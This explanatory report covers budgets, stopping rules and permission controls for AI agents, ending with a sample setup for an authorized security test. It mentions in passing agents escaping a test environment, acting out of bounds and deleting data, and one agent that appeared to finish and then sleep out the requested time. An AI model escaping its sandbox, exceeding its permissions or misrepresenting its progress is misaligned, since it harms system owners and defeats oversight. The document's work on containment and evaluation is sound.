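Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers about letting an agent act without approval. An attacker may not care if a failed exploit crashes the target, but a company cares if its own agent shuts down a working system. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on.

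As the Firefox experiment showed, publishing a fix can also help attackers, because the changed code reveals where the flaw was. A defender who uses agents to find and fix flaws faster therefore also has to deliver each fix to users sooner after publishing it.

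## Choosing budgets and stopping rules

A run that measures a model's capabilities needs a different budget from one that does useful work. A cap that ends promising runs spoils a measurement, but in everyday use most tasks need far less than the maximum, and every failed run costs money. In replays of recorded runs, starting a fresh run when an agent stopped early and ending runs that had little left to gain each did better than a plain time limit. Restarting an agent because it had stalled did not help. Limits on turns, tokens or time cannot rule out harmful actions, so an agent also needs permissions that are enforced regardless of what it decides to do.

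### Measuring the most a model can do

An evaluator can measure an agent's ability by raising the budget until the success rate levels off. To save compute, the evaluator can start with a generous cap, save the state of every run that reaches it, and continue only those runs to twice the cap. The evaluator can keep doubling the cap until a doubling raises the success rate by less than an amount chosen in advance, such as one percentage point.

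A curve can look flat because there were too few runs. Suppose 30 runs are still unsolved halfway through the budget and none succeeds in the second half. The true chance of a late success could still be nearly 10%, since at that rate 30 failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. With 300 unsolved runs, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 1%. Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so 30 runs spread over six tasks are weaker evidence than one run each of 30 tasks.

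A curve can also flatten because the agents stopped early, as they did in most AutoLab runs, so the evaluator should check how each run ended. If many agents stopped early, the harness can restart them or tell them to continue, and keep the best result.

Asking the agent to work longer is less reliable. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three agents 222 tasks and asked them to spend a set time on each, with three different times per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so in only 4%. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep. The longest requested time was typically 16 times the shortest, but it produced a higher score on only about a quarter of the tasks. Each agent ran each task only once per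 requested time, so some of those differences are due to chance.

A larger budget also doesn't fix other weaknesses. *Agent in a Bottle* reran the runs that had used up their 5 million tokens and let them continue past that limit. Before the reruns, 48 of the 60 artifacts performed clearly worse than the underlying model did when it answered directly. Afterward, 47 still did.

A published result should include the limits on tokens, turns and time, the number of runs per task, and how many runs reached each limit. Zheng and colleagues also recommend reporting the share of the budget used, the gain per hour of work, and whether the harness lets an agent stop. If evaluators record every intermediate score, others can later work out how the runs would have scored under a different stopping rule.

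### Setting a cap for useful work

For everyday use, a team can base its cap on the length of earlier runs. Gao and Peng tested this on their 100 coding tasks. They first ran each model without a turn limit, then capped it at the 25th, 50th or 75th percentile of the turns it had used. A quarter of the model's unlimited runs had been longer than the 75th-percentile cap. After every tool result, the harness showed the agent how many turns it had left.

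In another version, the agent started with a lower cap and got one extension if it ran out of turns. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the total cost.

| Turn cap | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75%, $585 | 63%, $408 | 62%, $322 |
| 75th percentile | 71%, $447 | 65%, $129 | 57%, $198 |
| 50th, extended to 75th | 70%, $387 | 64%, $98 | 59%, $174 |
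| 50th percentile | 63%, $384 | 52%, $82 | 57%, $163 |
| 25th, extended to 50th | 64%, $324 | 55%, $78 | 57%, $123 |
| 25th percentile | 60%, $313 | 26%, $51 | 49%, $120 |

The 75th-percentile cap cut costs by 24 to 68%, and the change in solved tasks ranged from five fewer to two more. Starting with a low cap and then extending it was 6 to 24% cheaper than using the matching fixed cap, and the change in solved tasks ranged from one fewer to three more. The lowest cap was a poor choice for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which submitted nothing on 63 tasks.

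Gao and Peng ran each configuration only once, so differences of two or three tasks could be chance. They also turned off prompt caching, which makes long transcripts cheaper to reread, so the percentage savings would probably be smaller in normal use. They took the percentiles from the same 100 tasks they tested on, whereas a team with new work would have to take them from the most similar tasks it has already run.

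### Telling the agent about its limit

The reminders may explain part of these results. To estimate how the agents would have done without them, Gao and Peng cut off the unlimited runs at each cap and counted every unfinished run as a failure. At the lowest cap, 44 turns, Claude 4 Sonnet would have solved 24% of the tasks, compared with 60% in the actual capped runs with reminders. A success curve from long runs can therefore badly underestimate how many tasks an agent solves when it knows its cap.

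That comparison probably overstates the value of the reminders. Cim's team found that coding agents often keep working long after they have a correct fix, so some of the cut-off runs may already have contained one. A harness that saves the code at the limit could recover that fix without a reminder.

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-Coder 30B 136 short programs to repair, with four runs per program in each condition. The cap of 1,532 tokens allowed about two attempts. One condition added an irrelevant sentence to the prompt, similar in length to the one stating the budget, to separate the effect of knowing the budget from the effect of adding any sentence.

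| Condition | Runs that succeeded | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, except a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Cap, nothing said about it | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap, irrelevant sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap, agent told its budget | 57.9% | 1,053 |

The cap lowered the success rate by 20 points and cut the tokens used per success to about a twelfth. Telling the agent about the cap was no better than adding an irrelevant sentence, and a running countdown didn't help either. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, the researchers would have credited the announcement with a 4.4-point gain.

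Search agents, by contrast, became more accurate when Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*) showed them how many searches and page visits they had used and had left. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2.6 points across three models and three sets of questions. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was as accurate with the display and 10 uses of each tool as it was with 100 uses and no display, and it cost 31% less. The display came with advice on how to spend the budget, and the researchers did not test an irrelevant message for comparison, so the information alone may not account for the gain.

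The results may differ because the tasks differ. In the program-repair test, every turn produced a complete program that the harness checked immediately, so the agent had little to plan. A search agent has to choose which leads to follow, and the coding agents in the turn-limit study had to submit their work before reaching the limit. Showing agents their remaining turns is easy and worth trying on tasks that need this kind of planning. It can backfire, as when the proof-shortening agents in *Par for the Proof* stopped with half their money unspent.

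Letting the agent set its own budget is a worse idea. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to predict how long a task would take them, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, depending on the model.

### Hard and soft limits

A hard limit ends the run, while a soft limit triggers something milder, such as a warning, compaction or human review. Most runs need both, because a hard stop can leave work half done. An agent stopped in the middle of a database change may leave the database worse than before, so the warning should come while the agent still has enough turns to clean up.

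Microsoft distinguishes limits on a single request from limits on a whole run in its description of TokenOps, a cost-control system. Every request in a loop can stay within its own limit while the run's total keeps growing. Sending easy requests to cheaper models lowers the expected bill, but it doesn't cap the cost of a run that never ends.

A conference talk on the same system (AI Engineer, 2026) proposed one shared budget for an agent and any sub-agents it starts. Without sharing, an agent with a $40 limit that starts ten sub-agents with the same limit could spend $440. The design halts the run only as a last resort, after trying remedies such as compaction. That order makes sense for controlling costs, but if an agent acts outside its scope, the halt should come first.

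### When another step is worth its cost

A cap ends good and bad runs at the same point. A better rule would estimate how much each run can still improve. Zheng and colleagues modeled when to stop a run on tasks where the agent submits versions of its work for grading and the best one counts. Their model uses the time since the run's last improvement and the run's headroom, which is the gap between its best score and the level that other runs reach on the task.

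The time since a run's last improvement predicted whether it would improve again soon, while its headroom, or how far its score could still rise, predicted the size of the next improvement. Among runs of the same model on the same task at the same point in the budget, each doubling of the time since the last improvement multiplied the odds of a new best score in the next step by 0.92 on AutoLab and 0.74 on FrontierSWE. It had no detectable effect on the size of the next improvement. When a run was 10 points behind the others, its next improvement was larger by 6.5 points on AutoLab and 8.7 points on FrontierSWE. In one case, two runs of GLM-5.2 on the same task had both stalled for about 10% of the budget. The one with 65 points went on to gain another 22.7, and the one with 91 points gained 1.0.

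The model divides a run into steps and uses these quantities:

- *g* is the headroom, *R* − *B*, where *R* is the reference level and *B* is the run's best score so far.
- *x* is the time since the last improvement.
- π*ₖ*(*x*) is the chance that the step after step *k* brings a new best score. It never rises as the run or the stall gets longer.
- μ(*g*) is the average size of that improvement. It never falls as headroom grows.
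- *c* is the cost of a step, expressed in points.

One more step then has an expected net gain of

π*ₖ*(*x*) × μ(*g*) − *c*.

Let *hₖ*(*x*) be the threshold headroom, the largest value of *g* for which this net gain is zero or less. A longer stall can lower the chance of improvement and so raise the threshold. Proposition 1 covers three cases, for any step before the deadline:

1. If *g* > *hₖ*(*x*), continuing is better than stopping.
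2. If *g* ≤ *hₖ*(0), stopping is best, even if the run has only just improved.
3. If the length of a stall doesn't affect the chance of improvement, the two thresholds are the same, and the best rule is to stop as soon as headroom is at or below the threshold. The threshold never falls as the run goes on.

The first case holds because taking one more step and then stopping beats stopping now. In the second, the best score never falls, so headroom never grows, and the chance of improvement is never higher than it would be right after an improvement. If a step isn't worth taking with the current headroom and that chance of improvement, no later step will be.

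Suppose the reference level is 80 points, each step deducts 1 point, and an improvement closes half the remaining headroom on average. The chance that a step brings an improvement is 20% just after an improvement and 10% after a long stall. The threshold headroom, where a step's expected gain equals the 1-point deduction, is then 10 points for a run that has just improved (0.2 × 5 = 1) and 20 points for a stalled run (0.1 × 10 = 1).

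| Best score | Headroom | Expected gain if just improved | Expected gain if stalled | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Stop in either case |
| 65 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.75 | Continue if just improved; undecided if stalled |
| 50 | 30 | 3.0 | 1.5 | Continue in either case |

The proposition doesn't determine whether to stop the stalled run with 65 points. The next step's expected gain is too small to justify taking it on its own, but a small improvement would bring the chance of another back up to 20% and could make further steps worthwhile. Zheng's team estimated that the length of a stall could change the decision at only 20% of steps on AutoLab and 28% on FrontierSWE.

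Capture-the-flag tasks are a special case because they give no partial credit. Until the agent finds the flag, its headroom stays the same and the time since its last improvement is the time since the start. If the flag is worth *V*, continuing is worthwhile as long as *V* times the chance of finding the flag in the next step exceeds the cost of that step. This amounts to comparing *V* with the cost of an additional flag. In the earlier made-up example, raising the budget from 10 to 20 million tokens cost $70 per additional flag, and raising it from 20 to 50 million cost $375. A tester who values a flag at $200 should choose 20 million.

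### Testing the rules on recorded runs

Because both benchmarks graded intermediate submissions, Zheng and colleagues could calculate the scores other stopping rules would have produced. They simulated stopping early by cutting recorded runs short, and simulated a restart by using another recorded run of the same model on the same task. The scores are out of 100.

| Rule | Compared with | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
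|---|---|---|---|
| Start a fresh run when the agent quits | One run with the same time budget | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Also restart after a stall of 20% of the budget | Restarting only when the agent quits | −4.6 | −11.5 |
| Stop when headroom is too small | Best tuned simpler rules, at half a budget | +5.9 | +5.4 |
| Stop when the stall is too long, same method | Best tuned simpler rules, at half a budget | +2.6 | +1.2 |

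Restarting after an agent quits mainly uses time that would otherwise go unused, so it takes more agent time than a single run. Restarting after a stall did no better than simpler tuned rules with the same amount of agent time, whether the stall lasted 5% or 30% of the budget. A restart discards the agent's work so far, and some stalled runs still had a lot left to gain.

Under the headroom rule, the harness checks the run after every 2.5% of its time budget. It looks up how much other models' runs with similar headroom and elapsed time gained over the next 10%, and ends the run if that gain is too small for the time it takes. It also starts a fresh run if the agent quits. The rule still gained 6.3 and 5.5 points when the researchers chose its settings on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half.

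Which rule helps a model more depends on when it usually stops. On AutoLab, the headroom rule added 14.2 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which usually works almost to the deadline. Restarts added 13.4 points for GPT-5.5, which usually stops early.

All these gains depend on keeping the best result. When the harness restarted the agent but returned the final state of the last attempt, scores were 7.7 and 8.6 points lower than with a single run. The calculations also assume that agents would behave the same way under a shorter budget, but Gao and Peng's results cast doubt on this.

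The larger obstacle is that calculating headroom requires other runs on the same task, which new work seldom has. Zheng's team tried replacing the reference level with the highest possible score and using data from other tasks. The gain fell to 2.4 points on AutoLab and to a statistically insignificant 0.6 on FrontierSWE. In a first test of a company's network, even the highest possible score is unknown, because nobody knows how many flaws there are to find. The remaining advice for new work is to use leftover budget for a fresh run when the agent quits, keep the best result, and not restart an agent just because it has stalled.

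### Recognizing a run that cannot succeed

An agent on AutoLab can nearly always improve its score, so the AutoLab results don't mean that every stalled agent should continue. If a task is blocked, the agent has nothing to gain by continuing, however far behind it is. A test for lack of progress should therefore check for evidence of a blocker as well as measure time.

One way to decide when to stop a run is to ask the model whether it can still finish the task. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models review their own recorded runs turn by turn and either estimate the remaining budget they would need or declare the task impossible. Ending each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most tokens but also gave up most often on runs that would have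 succeeded.

The models usually recognized failure late. When a failing run had used 60% of its budget, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time. The savings also don't account for the tokens used to ask after every turn. Asking only when the harness detects a warning sign would use fewer tokens. Such signs include repeated commands, several refusals of the same kind, or many turns without a result the harness can verify. The agent's own list of completed subtasks is a poor measure of progress, since an agent can keep dividing a problem into new subtasks without getting closer to a solution.

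The check works best if the agent has another option when the answer is "impossible," such as a tool like ImpasseBench's for handing the task to a person.

### What a cap cannot prevent

A cap limits a run's cost and how long the agent can act, but an agent can delete a database in one turn. In the attack on the Argentine healthcare organization, the agent needed at most 90 minutes to find and exploit a flaw. In Anthropic's most serious incident, the agent had settled on its plan by action 69.

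In the earlier example, an agent with a 0.1% chance of going out of bounds on each turn still had about a 10% chance of doing so in 100 turns. Permissions that block 99% of such actions would lower the chance to about 1%, even over 1,000 turns. Permissions can fail too, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, so it makes sense to use both permissions and turn limits.

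A cap on each run also doesn't limit the number of runs. A team that starts 1,000 runs with a $40 limit on each has authorized up to $40,000 of spending, and harmful actions that are rare in one run may become likely across all of them. The team needs a total budget and a way to stop every run at once.

### A configuration for an authorized security test

Suppose a company hires a tester to look for flaws in a copy of its web shop. The copy runs on two servers and contains no customer data. The tester's agent uses a model that costs the sample price AISI lists for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Under the earlier assumptions about transcript growth and compaction, a run of 1,000 turns would process about 70 million tokens and cost a little under $20 if the model's provider stores the transcript between turns.

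The settings below are illustrative. A team should adjust them after a few trial runs on a similar system.

| Control | Setting | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network filter | Only the two test servers are reachable | Attacks on outsiders, even if the agent thinks they are in scope | Damage to the test servers; flaws in the filter itself |
| Accounts | Test accounts that expire after 8 hours | Use of real accounts; access after the test | Passwords that the agent finds on the servers |
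| Traffic limit | 5 requests per second; 10 failed logins per account | Overload and mass password guessing | A single destructive request |
| Command limit | 3 minutes | Commands that hang | Scans that continue in the background |
| Turn limit | 400, with one extension to 1,000 | Long loops | One turn that starts a huge scan |
| Token limit | 80 million, shared with sub-agents | Very long outputs; too many sub-agents | Work by programs that don't call the model |
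| Cost limit | $40, shared with sub-agents | Unexpectedly high prices | Server costs and staff time |
| Clock limit | 8 hours | Waiting and slow background work | Harm in the first few minutes |
| Progress check | After 100 turns without a confirmed finding | Repetition and blocked approaches | Slow work that is about to succeed, which it may interrupt |
| Final report | Finished, blocked or uncertain, with evidence | Continuing because no other ending seems acceptable | False claims and giving up too soon |

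The network filter, the accounts and the traffic limit have to be outside the machine the agent controls, so that the agent can't switch them off. The prompt should still state which servers are in scope, because the agent can't learn from the filter what it may do to them.

Several of the limits overlap because each measures something different. For example, if the provider failed to store the transcript, 70 million tokens would cost about $140. This wouldn't trigger the token limit, but the cost limit would end the run after about 20 million tokens, or roughly 280 turns.

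AISI's Inspect checks token and cost limits when it calls the model, so the last response can exceed them. A separate limit on the length of each response keeps the excess small. Inspect's working-time limit doesn't count a background scan while the agent waits for something else, so AISI advises always setting a wall-clock limit as well.

For example, an agent might report at turn 150 that it has found a flaw that lets it read the shop's order database. A separate program repeats the attack and confirms it, which resets the progress check. By turn 250, the agent has no new confirmed finding, so the harness lists the actions that the servers or the filter have refused and asks the agent either to name a permitted approach it hasn't tried or to file its final report. The agent names one and continues. If it still has no new confirmed finding by turn 350, the tester reads the transcript and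 decides whether the run should go on. At turn 400, the agent gets the extension only if it has a new confirmed finding from the last 100 turns or the tester approves.

When the run ends, the harness shuts down the agent's machine, along with any background scans running on it, and cancels the test accounts. The tester then checks the two servers for programs or accounts the agent left behind.

If the agent had reported at turn 60 that it was finished, the harness could have used the remaining budget for a fresh run and combined the confirmed findings of both runs. If an agent reports that it is blocked, the harness should send the report to the tester instead, because a fresh run would probably meet the same obstacle.
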